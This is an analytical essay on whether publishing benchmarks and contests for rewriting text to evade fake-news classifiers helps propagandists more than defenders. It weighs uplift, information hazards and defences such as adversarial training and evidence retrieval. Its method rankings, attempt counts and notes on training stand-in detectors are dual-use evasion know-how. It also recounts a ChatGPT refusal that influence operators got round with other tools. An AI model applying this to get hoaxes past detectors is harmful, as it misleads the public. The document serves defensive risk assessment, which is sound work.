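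In both fact-checking partnerships and community notes, people judge whether a claim is true. Rewording can still matter in a partnership, because once a fact-checker has rated a story, software looks for copies to label and may miss a reworded one. This software looks for duplicates and doesn't assess credibility, so a program that changes a fake-news detector's classification offers no particular advantage over any other way of rewording the story. Community notes depend on readers noticing that a claim is false, so calmer wording might delay a note, but this is a guess about readers and does not follow from any result on classifiers.

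The Digital Services Act also requires large platforms to publish reports on their use of automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy. These reports are a poor measure of what fake-news classifiers do, because their totals include spam, nudity, scams and counterfeit goods. Software could make nearly all of a platform's decisions without ever judging whether a news story was true. The overall error rate could also be low even if the error rate on rewritten hoaxes was high.

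So *a* is probably small for an ordinary false news story on the platforms whose policies are best known. It could be larger on a news aggregator or a small forum that relies on a single off-the-shelf classifier. Someone misusing the methods would gain more from a good rewrite there, though such sites usually have fewer readers.

### Reaching readers

Once a post is online, its reach seems to depend much more on the account that posted it than on its wording. In an operation linked to the Russian network Rybar, a user generated seven tweets with one prompt, and six accounts on X each posted one of them. The most successful tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably explains the difference. Six tweets are a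 small sample, but their reach differed by a factor of more than 2,600, whereas doubling the success rate of a rewriting program would at most double the number of people misled.

Most coordinated posts reach very few people. One Chinese unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3 per cent) received over 300 shares or comments. These figures come from the unit's own status report, whose writers had reason to present the results favourably. In Moldova, 118 bots posted 3,639 comments advertising a video that attacked President Sandu, but the video had only about 1,400 views by 16 September.

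Some campaigns do much better. OpenAI rates them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity that stays on one platform, to 6. It placed the Argentine and African operations at the low end of category 4 because they got articles into regional news outlets. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that in October 2026 OpenAI rated two further campaigns at 4 and 5, the first campaigns it considered high-impact.

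These campaigns succeeded by borrowing credibility. The African articles mostly appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI could find no credible evidence that he exists. One of the October campaigns set up a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published was these employees' own original research. Both campaigns had to convince people, but neither needed to get a flagged text past a classifier. A Ghanaian news site even published an article from the African operation that was garbled because somebody had stripped out the em-dashes.

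### Persuading them

According to DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), it is still an open question whether such campaigns change opinions. Views and shares don't measure changes in opinion, because people share things they already believed, and some who see a false story reject it.

Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia give the most striking figures, but in a walkthrough that illustrates a capability rather than documenting a campaign. In it, a system of cooperating AI programs runs a seven-day health disinformation campaign that reaches over 85,000 people. Searches for "natural heart supplements" rise by 35 per cent in the targeted groups, and 347 genuine users repeat the campaign's talking points. Even taken at face value, those users are about 0.4 per cent of the people reached, and the result can't be credited to wording, because the system also uses invented personas, chooses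 when to post and spreads its message across several platforms.

The formula above leaves out harms other than persuasion. Thousands of comments can make a fringe opinion look popular even if nobody believes any particular comment. The Chinese operators whom OpenAI describes also tried to wear down dissidents with insults, a fake obituary and false reports to platforms, and they claimed that some of their targets had fallen silent. For flooding and harassment, the number of posts and accounts matters more than whether each text looks like credible news. A duplicate filter therefore hinders such operations more than a fake-news detector does, and any language model can help an operator get around the filter.

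### What a lack of reports shows

None of the investigators cited here connects a campaign with a published counterfactual program, with CEval or with BODEGA. How reassuring this is depends on whether they would have noticed. Let *q* be the probability, before looking at any reports, that some campaign has used such a program, and let *d* be the probability that investigators would have discovered and published it if so. Given that no report has appeared, the probability of use becomes

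*q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*).

If *q* is 20 per cent, the silence lowers the probability to about 5 per cent when *d* is 80 per cent, but only to about 18 per cent when *d* is 10 per cent.

For downloaded research code, *d* is probably low. AI companies see what people ask of their own models, but not what someone does with an open program on their own computer. Platforms see the finished post, but the text alone rarely reveals which program produced it, and the detector does not flag a successful evasion. Fewer people may also be looking for disinformation. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) describes the dismantling of American efforts against it, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center.

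The lack of reported cases is more informative about commercial language models. OpenAI noticed requests as small as removing em-dashes, so it would probably have noticed users who repeatedly pasted in flagged stories and asked for versions that would get past a fake-news detector. Its reports of February and June 2026 describe no such users. This suggests that the practice is uncommon among the operators it catches, or that they see no need for it.

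Even this evidence is limited. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister, and the model refused. The campaign apparently went ahead with other tools, and OpenAI learned of it because the same user returned to ChatGPT a few weeks later and asked it to polish a status report.

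## What a published comparison adds for a misuser

When ChatGPT refused to help with the Takaichi campaign, the planners lost only whatever advantage it had over the next best tool. Similarly, someone who wants to get a hoax past a detector can already do a good deal without CEval, so publishing the benchmark adds to the risk only if it lets them do more.

### Uplift and its baseline

Let *A* be everything a misuser can already use, including earlier papers, public code and commercial language models. Let *S* be the rate of success they would achieve with a given set of resources, where success means that a story passes the detector and still makes its false claim. The uplift from a publication *P* is then

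uplift = *S*(*A* and *P*) − *S*(*A*).

Suppose someone could get 35 of 100 flagged hoaxes past a detector using what is already public, and 40 after reading a new paper. The paper's uplift is 5 percentage points, however alarming the paper looks. The uplift shrinks as publicly available tools improve, for instance when a company releases a better language model. It can even be negative if the paper leads its reader to choose a worse method.

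The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". A ranking of published methods fits his category of attention hazard better than data hazard (such as a weapon blueprint) or idea hazard (such as the bare idea that the weapon is possible). The methods are already public, but an adversary with countless options faces "a vast search task", and pointing out the most potent ones shortens the search. Bostrom's categories help identify ways a benchmark could do harm, but he explicitly leaves aside how common or serious such harms are.

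In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) ask how much risk openly released AI models add to what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already make possible. They call this the marginal risk. Under their framework, an analyst identifies a threat, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. When they applied it to seven studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. The study on disinformation neither described existing defences nor gave evidence of marginal risk. The framework can be applied to benchmarks fairly easily, though Kapoor and colleagues warn that it cannot settle whether to release something, because it does not weigh the benefits.

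Judging each paper by what it adds to everything else published can miss the harm that papers do together. If two teams publish the same useful ranking, neither adds anything once the other is out, although a misuser with neither would be worse off. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, therefore reject the excuse that a paper adds little to the existing literature or that somebody else would soon have published it. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make.

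CEval has a near-duplicate of this kind. Later in 2024, *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five programs on two datasets. Both papers found that older programs with access to the classifier were good at changing its output, while newer ones built on language models wrote more natural text but often failed to change the label. Someone who had read either paper would learn little from the other. Uplift is still the right measure of what one paper changes, but adding up the uplift of every paper in a field can greatly understate their combined effect.

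A benchmark can help a misuser by providing a ranking of methods, code, and data and target classifiers to practise on. It may also draw their attention to evasion, or spur researchers to build stronger methods that other people misuse. The help from the ranking is the easiest to quantify.

### What CEval's ranking is worth

Nguyen and colleagues ran four programs on 488 film reviews and on pairs of short sentences. For each pair, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They had ChatGPT grade the grammar, cohesion and fluency of the results from 1 to 5.

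| Program | Used the target classifier while rewriting | Flip rate, film reviews | Flip rate, sentence pairs | Average text quality, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICE | Yes | 1.00 | 0.85 | 2.77 |
| GBDA | Yes | 0.97 | 0.94 | 2.30 |
| CREST | No | 0.71 | 0.39 | 2.27 |
| Llama 2 | No | 0.70 | 0.39 | 3.14 |
| Mean of the four | | 0.85 | 0.64 | 2.62 |

No program was best on every measure. Llama 2 wrote the best text, graded above even the human experts' 2.96, but it made the largest edits and flipped the fewest reviews. MICE made the smallest edits of the four programs, though they were still larger than people's edits.

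Suppose a misuser cares only about flipping labels. If they picked one of the four programs at random, they could expect to flip about 85 per cent of the film reviews. With the ranking, they would choose MICE, which flipped practically all of them, a gain of about 15 percentage points. On the sentence pairs, the best program beat the average by 30 points, so a ranking there would add twice as much. But a misuser who had seen only the film results would choose MICE for the sentence pairs too, and would gain 21 points over a random choice.

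These figures are upper limits in one respect, because MICE and GBDA use the target classifier while they rewrite, and outsiders rarely have that access to a platform's detector. A misuser without it would have to choose between CREST and Llama 2, whose flip rates differ by 0.01 on film reviews and not at all on sentence pairs, so the ranking by flip rate would barely help. Llama 2 does get better quality grades, but the misuser could probably see that it writes better by reading a few rewrites from each program.

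A misuser who does have access can run the programs and count the flips. To tell two methods apart with reasonable confidence, they need to try each on about

*n* = 8*p*(1 − *p*) / Δ²

texts, where *p* is the methods' average success rate and Δ is the difference between them. With success rates around one half, a difference of 0.30 shows up after about 22 texts, whereas a difference of 0.03 takes about 2,200. So a published ranking saves the most testing when the methods are nearly equal, and then choosing the better one hardly matters. Where the choice matters a great deal, an afternoon of trial and error would often reveal the answer, once the programs are running.

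### Why the ranking transfers poorly to fake news

CEval gives a program credit for making a negative review positive, which usually means reversing what the review says. A misuser wants to change the detector's label but keep the false claim, so the program that scores best could be one that reverses the claim the misuser wants to spread.

Fake-news classifiers may also be harder to fool. Przybyła and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a fake-news classifier resisted attacks significantly better than topic or sentiment classifiers. A flip rate near 1.00 on film reviews is therefore a poor predictor of the flip rate on news, even for someone with full access.

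The ranking of the methods can also change. The experiments in *iFlip* include three existing methods that prompt a language model to rewrite a text, tested on film reviews and on news articles sorted into four topics. Each method is run with three different language models, so we can check how someone would fare if they chose the method that did best on film reviews and then used it on news.

| Language model | Flip rate on news of the film-review winner | Mean flip rate on news of all three methods | Gain from using the film ranking |
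|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.40 | 0.41 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 0.36 | 0.32 | +0.04 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.42 | 0.53 | −0.11 |

With the largest model, the simplest method came first on film reviews, flipping 92 per cent of them, but last on news. A misuser who used the film ranking to choose a method for news would have done worse than by picking at random. The news task was sorting articles by topic, not judging whether they were true, so these figures don't directly measure how well the methods work on hoaxes. But if a ranking doesn't hold from film reviews to news topics, there is little reason to trust it for fake news.

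A misuser interested in fake news also already had a more relevant ranking from BODEGA. On each of its four tasks, the program with the highest flip rate beat the average of all eight by 19 to 25 percentage points. That is a larger gain than CEval's ranking offers on film reviews, and BODEGA tests the kind of classifier this misuser wants to evade. CEval's ranking therefore probably adds nothing to what BODEGA already provided. However, BODEGA's flip rates have their own weakness, because they count rewrites that changed the claim.

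### When the leaderboard points the wrong way

The InCrediblAE contest makes a better estimate possible. The rewrites that people checked there had all changed the verdict of the hardened fact-checking classifier, which the organisers had trained to resist attacks. Multiplying a team's flip rate by the share of its flips that kept the meaning therefore gives the share of all its texts that achieved both:

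P(flipped and kept) = P(flipped) × P(kept, given flipped).

| Place on the leaderboard | Flip rate | Share of flips that kept the meaning | Share of all texts that did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

A misuser who picked a team's method at random could expect a score of 0.35, the mean of the last column. Choosing the leaderboard winner's method would give them 0.11, which is 24 percentage points lower. Looking up the automatic scores for this classifier would not help, because the second-placed team has the highest of those but only 0.07 in the last column.

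The human scores support the opposite conclusion. Choosing the team that kept the meaning most often gives 0.50, and combining both columns leads to the fifth-placed team, which gives 0.65. Someone who reads the published comparison carefully therefore gains up to 30 points, while someone who reads only the leaderboard loses 24. Przybyła and colleagues published the human scores in the same paper and warned that the two evaluations disagreed, so a careful reader would not be misled for long.

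These figures depend on the 100 rewrites that people judged being representative of all of a team's successes. With samples of that size, the difference between 0.62 and 0.65 could easily be chance. The figures are also limited by the human check, which covered flips in both directions, applied a strict standard of meaning and did not test whether readers would believe the rewritten claims. If some methods are better at getting true claims rejected than at getting false ones accepted, the order could change.

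The ranking might also change if a detector allowed only 50 attempts per text. Against this classifier, the fifth-placed team's method tried about 200 versions of each text, the third-placed team's about 90 and the sixth-placed team's about 43. The contest results don't show how the methods would rank under such a limit.

A misuser could also avoid being misled by the leaderboard without published human scores. Reading ten rewrites is enough to tell a method that keeps the meaning in 7 per cent of flips from one that keeps it in 99 per cent. Someone posting a single hoax would surely read it first, discard a version that had lost the meaning and try another method. The comparison is more useful to an operator who wants to rewrite thousands of texts without checking them all, though even that operator could check a small sample first.

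### Code and practice targets

Kapoor and colleagues note that people could make fake sexual images with photo-editing software long before AI, but that openly released image models, once adapted to a particular victim, made this much easier for non-experts. Ready-made code for rewriting text could in principle have the same effect.

CEval's code offers a misuser much less. Nguyen and colleagues included only programs whose makers had already published reproducible code, and they took both target classifiers from TextAttack, a public toolkit released in 2020. CEval combines these parts in one package with a common set of measures. This can save a misuser days of work installing them separately and making them run on the same data, but it adds no capability that was not already public.

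Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a piece of knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Publishing code widens the zone to include less skilled people. For CEval, people in the zone can run research software and have access to a suitable detector, but could not have assembled four public programs themselves. There can't be many such people. Shevlane and Dafoe rightly insist on considering all potential wrongdoers, since the most capable ones need no help. Here the least capable ones also seem to gain little, because a chatbot would be far easier for them to use.

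The code also makes the ranking less useful to a misuser. Once all the programs run from one package, a misuser can test them on their own texts and has less need of anyone else's results. Adding the gain from the code to the gain from the ranking would therefore overstate the total.

Practice targets are potentially more useful. A platform may limit how often someone can post, but a misuser can attack a classifier on their own computer as many times as they like. Przybyła and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the training data can train a stand-in for the real detector and query it without limit. InCrediblAE supplied ready-made stand-ins by giving participants three trained classifiers for each of five tasks, along with about 400 to 600 texts per task to attack. The organisers have kept the code and data public.

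Most of this was available before the contest. Four of the five tasks used corpora that other researchers had published, and fine-tuning a standard language model on such a corpus is routine. The fifth, on COVID-19 misinformation in tweets, was new. It had only 1,130 training texts, and its classifiers learned to recognise support for known false claims about one disease, so they would be poor substitutes for a general news detector.

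Lessons learned from a stand-in may also fail against the real target, even when the stand-in was trained for the same task. CEval gives a rough idea of how much success can be lost. MICE and CREST are both mask-and-refill programs, but MICE checked its drafts against the target classifier and CREST against its own. CREST's flip rate was 29 points lower than MICE's on film reviews and 46 points lower on sentence pairs. The programs also choose which words to replace in different ways, so the difference in classifier may not explain the whole gap.

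CEval's own classifiers are no use for practising on news, because neither of them judges credibility.

### Attention to an old idea

The idea of evading fake-news detectors was far from new when the CEval statement drew attention to it. Przybyła and colleagues trace research on adapting text to beat a classifier back to work on spam in 2004, and list experiments against misinformation detectors from 2019 onwards. Anyone whose post has been removed in moderation might also think of rewording it.

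Bostrom warns that an idea that is already public can still do harm, because repeated discussion makes it more salient. That concern applies more to a method few people have heard of than to a sentence in the ethics statement of a technical paper, which potential misusers are unlikely to read. Rewording is also not clearly one of their most potent options, since the most successful campaigns seem to have depended on it little. If a propagandist read CEval and spent a month on counterfactual programs instead of a more effective method, the paper might even reduce harm.

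### The spur to stronger methods

Bostrom uses the term "development hazard" for harm that comes from progress in a field, regardless of who misuses that progress. Benchmarks exist to speed up progress, so their developers bear more responsibility for this kind of harm than for harm that arises in other ways.

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that future work could combine the two kinds of program they had compared, for instance by using the target classifier to guide a language model, and McAleese and Keane recommended the same. *iFlip* does this by having the target classifier check each draft before the language model refines it. With Llama 3.3 and several sorts of feedback together, it flipped 97.5 per cent of news topics, compared with 41.6 per cent for a plain prompt, but a measure of similarity to the original fell from 0.71 to 0.46. The drop is unsurprising, since a sports report has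 to change a lot to become a business report, but it would make much of the gain useless to someone who needs the content to stay the same.

Nobody can say how much of this progress CEval caused, because language models that revise their own work were already common in other areas and two research groups had independently suggested the combination. The effect of a contest with a deadline and a fixed leaderboard is easier to see.

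Before InCrediblAE, the best reference method available to its organisers averaged a BODEGA score of 0.43 over the fifteen combinations of task and classifier. The winning team averaged 0.75, and four of the six teams beat the reference. Taken at face value, a single contest raised the state of the art by about three-quarters. The winners did this largely by adjusting and combining existing methods, some of them from public toolkits, so the contest seems to have rewarded a thorough search of existing methods.

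Much of the apparent progress disappears under human scoring, at least for fact-checking. The four teams that beat the reference averaged 0.24 on the combined measure of flipping the verdict and keeping the meaning, while the two that fell short of it averaged 0.57. This often happens when teams compete on an imperfect measure.

Some of the progress was probably real. The reference method flipped 79 per cent of texts against the hardened fact-checking classifier, but nobody judged whether those rewrites kept their meaning. To match the fifth-placed team's 0.65, at least 83 per cent of its successful rewrites would have had to do so. In the earlier hand check, 15 of its 20 highest-scoring fact-checking rewrites kept their meaning, but they were made against a weaker classifier and judged by a more lenient standard. The fifth-placed team had therefore probably improved on the reference method,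 despite ranking below it on the leaderboard. More of the progress may be real on partisan news, where small edits seldom alter the message and the best score against the hardened classifier rose from 0.38 to 0.83.

The stronger methods also needed more attempts. On rumours, the reference method tried about 950 versions of each text against the hardened classifier, while the second-placed team's method tried more than 15,000. Przybyła and colleagues recommend limiting access to the classifier for this reason. A method that needs thousands of attempts is an improvement in the laboratory but may not be one against a platform.

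### If a commercial model is the alternative

All of these gains depend on what the misuser would otherwise have done, and a misuser is unlikely to pick a research program at random. Most people would ask a commercial language model to reword the story. In Mehdiyev's experiment, a single request of this kind got up to about two-fifths of fake articles past a style-based detector. If such a request succeeds with probability *e*₀ and the best method in a comparison with probability *e*₁, the comparison can add at most *e*₁ − *e*₀, or nothing if *e*₀ is larger.

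No published experiment compares the best specialised method with a simple prompt on the same fake-news detector. Results on film reviews, both against BERT classifiers, suggest that the gap is closing. In *CEval*, the best program flipped the labels of 30 percentage points more reviews than a simple prompt to Llama 2 did. In *iFlip*, the best method beat a simple prompt to Llama 3.3 by only about 8 points. For news-topic classification, however, the gap was still 56 points, so simple prompts cannot yet replace specialised methods on every task.

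Ready-made code still has one advantage over a commercial model, because no company sees what a person does with it. Kapoor and colleagues list the lack of monitoring as a distinctive property of openly released models. But anyone who wants that privacy can get it without a benchmark, by downloading an open language model and asking it to reword a story. A person who already uses a chatbot to edit their writing also hardly needs a research paper to draw their attention to this use.

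Detectors to practice against remain more useful, because a misuser can't learn from a language model alone how a particular detector will score a text. With a commercial model and a good stand-in for the detector, a misuser could make repeated attempts with feedback, which worked much better than a single attempt in the experiment by Pfründer and colleagues. The contest's trained classifiers would be more useful for this than its leaderboard, although a technically skilled person could train similar ones on older public data.

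Benchmarks' role in encouraging new methods may become more important as language models improve, because a program that guides a model with feedback benefits from every better model. What such programs become good at depends on what benchmarks reward. The InCrediblAE leaderboard rewarded many rewrites that would have been useless to a propagandist. If the organisers had ranked teams by human scores and flip rates together, the teams would have had a strong reason to spend those months learning to keep false claims intact.

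## What openness gives defenders, and what authors have held back

A program that rewords a hoax but keeps its false claim is useful to people who run detectors as well as to propagandists. To train a detector to recognise reworded hoaxes, a platform needs examples, which published methods and benchmarks provide. How much this helps depends on whether a detector trained on one set of rewrites also works on new ones.

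### Training a detector on rewritten texts

The usual defence is to run a rewriting program against the detector, add the rewrites that evade detection to the training data with their original labels, and retrain the detector. The defender then repeats the attack to see whether fewer rewrites evade detection.

To make the hardened classifier for InCrediblAE, Przybyła and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the ordinary texts, attacked it with an existing word-replacement program, and then trained it again on the ordinary texts and the successful rewrites together. The attack needed so much computing that for partisan news they ran it on only 6,000 of about 60,000 training articles. The six teams first saw the hardened classifier a week before their entries were due.

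The table compares the hardened classifier with an ordinary BERT classifier. Each cell gives the share of verdicts changed, first for BERT and then for the hardened classifier.

| Task | Program used in the training | Average of the six teams | Highest of the six teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 70% → 32% | 75% → 57% | 99% → 97% |
| Partisan news | 96% → 67% | 82% → 70% | 100% → 100% |
| COVID-19 | 74% → 68% | 85% → 78% | 98% → 100% |
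| Rumours | 44% → 41% | 49% → 46% | 80% → 87% |
| Fact-checking | 77% → 79% | 95% → 86% | 100% → 100% |

On propaganda and partisan news, the hardened classifier resisted the program it had trained against much better than BERT did. It resisted the teams' programs less well on average, and the most successful team did about as well against it as against BERT. The classifier seems to have learned the patterns in one program's changes, which are of limited use against a program that changes text differently.

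The training gave no protection on fact-checking, even against the program that had supplied the rewrites. Wrong labels may be the reason, though nobody has tested this. When a word-replacement program changes a year in a true claim, the claim usually becomes false but keeps its "credible" label in the training data. A classifier trained on many such examples learns to accept false claims. The earlier hand check of BODEGA's best rewrites suggests that such wrong labels could be common. Defenders therefore need rewrites that preserve the original claim, just as misusers do, and have the same trouble identifying them.

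The contest had no RoBERTa without the extra training, so some of the improvement over BERT may come from the newer model rather than the training. The table also exaggerates how many hoaxes would get through, because it counts accurate texts that the classifier came to reject and because the strongest entries on fact-checking rarely kept the original meaning.

Even where hardening failed to stop an attack, it often made the attack slower. The second-placed team's program tried about 4,100 versions of each propaganda sentence against BERT and 10,300 against the hardened classifier. On COVID-19 tweets the number rose from 2,600 to 6,500, but on fact-checking it fell from about 1,400 to 500. The extra attempts matter only if the platform limits how often someone can try, so hardening and rate limits are more useful together than separately.

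### Judging a neutral version of every article

Fake-news researchers began training detectors on rewrites by language models some years ago. SheepDog, a detector trained on restyled articles, dates from 2024. *MPCG* (2025) cites experiments by SheepDog's developers in which restyling lowered the F1 of fake-news detectors by up to 38 per cent.

Tahmasebi and colleagues later tested SheepDog on political articles rewritten in a different tone, a kind of rewriting it had not been trained on. Its macro-F1 fell by 11.5 points, compared with 21.5 for an ordinary RoBERTa detector. On celebrity news, the drops were 6.4 and 16.1 points. Training on one kind of rewrite thus roughly halved the drop caused by another, which is more encouraging than the InCrediblAE results.

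Their own detector, AdSent, uses a language model to rewrite every training article in a neutral tone, then trains Llama 3.1 to distinguish real from fake using only the neutral versions. It also rewrites each new article in a neutral tone before judging it, so a misuser gains little by toning down a hoax.

If every rewording that keeps an article's claims had the same neutral version, a detector that judges the neutral version would have to give them all the same verdict, and evasion would be impossible. No language model is that consistent, but Tahmasebi and colleagues found that neutralising articles removed most of the effect of tone on a detector's overall score. They rewrote political articles to be positive, negative or neutral, then neutralised them all. A prompted detector's F1 on each of the three sets stayed within two points of its score on articles neutralised once.

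On 45 fake and 45 real political articles, all in neutral versions, the detectors did as follows:

| Detector | Fake articles flagged, of 45 | Real articles flagged, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trained detector | 18 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1, prompted only | 16 | 5 |
| SheepDog | 44 | 14 |
| AdSent | 38 | 4 |

SheepDog caught the most fakes, but it flagged too many true articles to be of much use to a platform. Suppose again that 1,000 of 100,000 articles are false. At these rates, SheepDog would catch about 980 of them and wrongly flag 30,800 true articles, while AdSent would catch about 840 and wrongly flag 8,800. About nine of every ten articles AdSent flagged would still be true, so a platform could use it to choose what moderators read but not to remove articles automatically.

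This took almost nothing away from AdSent's performance on unaltered political articles, where its macro-F1 was 89.9, the same as SheepDog's. AdSent also beat SheepDog by about five points on average on the restyled articles that SheepDog's developers had published, although that amounts to only four or five articles in 90. On neutral celebrity news, it caught 72 per cent of the fakes, compared with 25 per cent for Llama with a prompt alone.

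It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the neutral tone, because the comparison did not include a Llama model trained on the original articles. Ordinary training may explain a good part of it. A platform would also have to run a language model over every incoming article before passing it to the detector, which takes far more computation than scoring the article with a small classifier. Tone is also only one cue, and a detector that no longer relies on it may still depend on recurring topics or names, which vary between collections. SheepDog, trained on the political articles and tested on a collection of satire, hoaxes and propaganda, had a macro-F1 of only 66. AdSent did better on that collection, but its score also fell when the articles were neutral.

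Wei and colleagues describe related methods that train a detector to separate an article's content from its style. They think more work is needed to link robustness to changed text with robustness in real use, especially when a platform personalises or recommends the content.

### Training against an attacker that adapts

A defender who trains once on a fixed set of rewrites will fall behind as soon as the attacker changes method. In *RADAR*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a detector and an attacker against each other for five rounds. In each round, the attacker, a small language model, turned 500 real news articles into false ones in the same sober style. The detector learned from these and 500 real articles, and the attacker received written criticism of its attempts before the next round. To judge an article, the detector also looked up three related passages in an archive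 of about 811,000 news articles.

The attacker turned true stories into false ones, so the experiment doesn't measure evasion, but it does show whether a detector benefits from facing an attacker that improves.

Ma and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random fake article as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Averaged over three attacking models, the results were:

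| Training of the detector, which could look up evidence | AUC |
|---|---|
| Once, on 2,500 fakes from a fixed attacker | 67.7% |
| In five rounds, with a fixed attacker | 69.9% |
| In five rounds, with an attacker that improved | 75.0% |

Facing an improving attacker instead of a fixed one raised the detector's score by about five points. Looking up evidence helped more. Without it, the detector that had faced the improving attacker scored 63.3 per cent, nearly 12 points lower. But the evidence had to be relevant. Passages that shared little wording with the article made no difference, while those that shared more added about ten points. The archive would not help with a rumour about an event that no newspaper has covered yet.

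When Ma and colleagues removed the written criticism from the attacker, the detector's AUC fell by 2.5 points on average. When they also removed the examples of earlier successes, it fell by 4.9 points in total. The features that make the attacker more dangerous therefore also make the detector better, so a team that publishes a weak attacker as a precaution gives defenders less to train with.

The gains are modest in absolute terms, since the best detector still ranked one in four pairs in the wrong order. They also come from a single collection of news, and Ma and colleagues leave measuring how much the results vary between training runs to later work.

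### Whether fixed tests go stale

The test texts in a contest are fixed, but users on a platform keep writing new ones, as Przybyła and colleagues point out, and someone whose post the system rejects may edit it and try again. A detector that scores well on last year's rewrites may therefore have learned only those rewrites.

BODEGA and CEval are partly protected from this because they fix the source texts and the measures but let anyone bring a new rewriting program. A downloadable file of finished rewrites is not protected, because once developers train detectors on it, it no longer tests them on anything unfamiliar.

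In *MPCG*, language models, each playing a persona, retold false and true claims in three rounds, and the macro-F1 of existing detectors fell by as much as 35.6 points. Nearly all of the drop came in the first round. The retold claims also drifted steadily from the originals, and some had probably become different claims, so the drop does not measure evasion. But it suggests that a single batch of new material can reveal most of the weaknesses that an old test missed.

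Ma and colleagues tested such a batch, using fake articles by GPT-5.3 Instant, which had played no part in training. The AUC of the adaptively trained detector fell from 75.0 to 69.4 per cent, and that of the detector trained against a fixed attacker fell from 69.9 to 64.5. Adaptive training therefore kept its advantage, although the older test had overstated the performance of both detectors. Access to evidence does not keep a detector safe permanently either. Chen, Huang and Dhingra found in *Real-time Fake News from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) that repeated rewriting cut the AUC of a strong detector with retrieval by 17.5 points.

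A fresh test needs new genuine articles as much as new attacks. Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2024), in *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World*, found signs of a trade-off in detectors of AI-written text. Detectors that resisted evasion better tended to be fitted too closely to the human-written text used as a reference. SheepDog's false alarms on neutral news look like the same problem. A benchmark that only added attacks each year would reward detectors that flag more and more text, genuine or not. Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues published a benchmark that others can extend, and argued that it should test both resistance to evasion and performance on unfamiliar human writing.

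Keeping a benchmark current could increase the risk of misuse, because every update could publish a new and better attack. The organisers could avoid this by keeping the newest rewrites private and scoring detectors that developers submit. Outsiders would then have to trust the organisers' labels, including their judgement that each rewrite still makes the false claim. That would require a lot of trust, given how badly the automatic measures performed in InCrediblAE.

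### When publication helps defence more than attack

Shevlane and Dafoe list factors that decide whether published knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. The factors for attackers are whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can understand and apply it, how much else they need, and whether they can turn knowledge meant for defence into an attack. For defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask some of the same questions, and also how many more people will work on a solution after publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to implement.

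Software flaws are usually easy to fix. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and an automatic update delivers it to everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a method published in 2003 for working out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys and replace the locks. They warn that AI researchers have borrowed the case for openness from computer security without checking whether AI is more like software or locks.

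A platform can update a central fake-news detector for everyone at once, without asking users to do anything. But retraining doesn't remove the weakness the way a software patch does, because a style-based detector still judges only wording. Looking up evidence addresses this weakness more directly. In the RADAR experiment, it helped the detector more than training against an improving attacker did, though only for events that someone had already reported.

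Publication also does little to alert defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that a warning is redundant when a technology has one obvious misuse, and defenders have long known that people can reword a hoax. Defenders still lack material to train and test on, and they have made good use of what others published. The hardened classifier came from a public attack program, AdSent's developers tested their system on SheepDog's restyled articles, and RADAR's test collection came from published research on attacks.

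A small calculation shows what the balance depends on. Let *v* be the share of people rewriting hoaxes who use a published method, and let Δ be how much it raises their success rate. Let *u* be the share of rewritten hoaxes that go to platforms which retrain on the published material, and let δ be the resulting fall in everyone's success rate there. If the method gives no advantage on the retrained platforms, the average success rate changes by

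(1 − *u*)*v*Δ − *uδ*.

Publication reduces evasion when *u*, the share of hoaxes that meet a retrained detector, is greater than *v*Δ / (*v*Δ + δ). Suppose one misuser in ten uses the method (*v*), it raises their success by 5 points (Δ), and retraining lowers everyone's success by 10 points (δ). Publication then reduces evasion if more than about 5 per cent of hoaxes meet a retrained detector. If retraining lowers success by only 1 point, more than a third must.

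The numbers are invented, but the formula shows why publication can favour the defence even when it helps attackers. Few propagandists read research papers, so *v* is small, whereas a better detector checks every hoax that reaches it. The argument can fail if δ or *u* is too small. Hardening barely affected the strongest InCrediblAE entries, which would put δ near zero against attackers like them. And *u* may be small where it matters most, because a small forum that relies on a single off-the-shelf classifier probably has nobody to retrain it.

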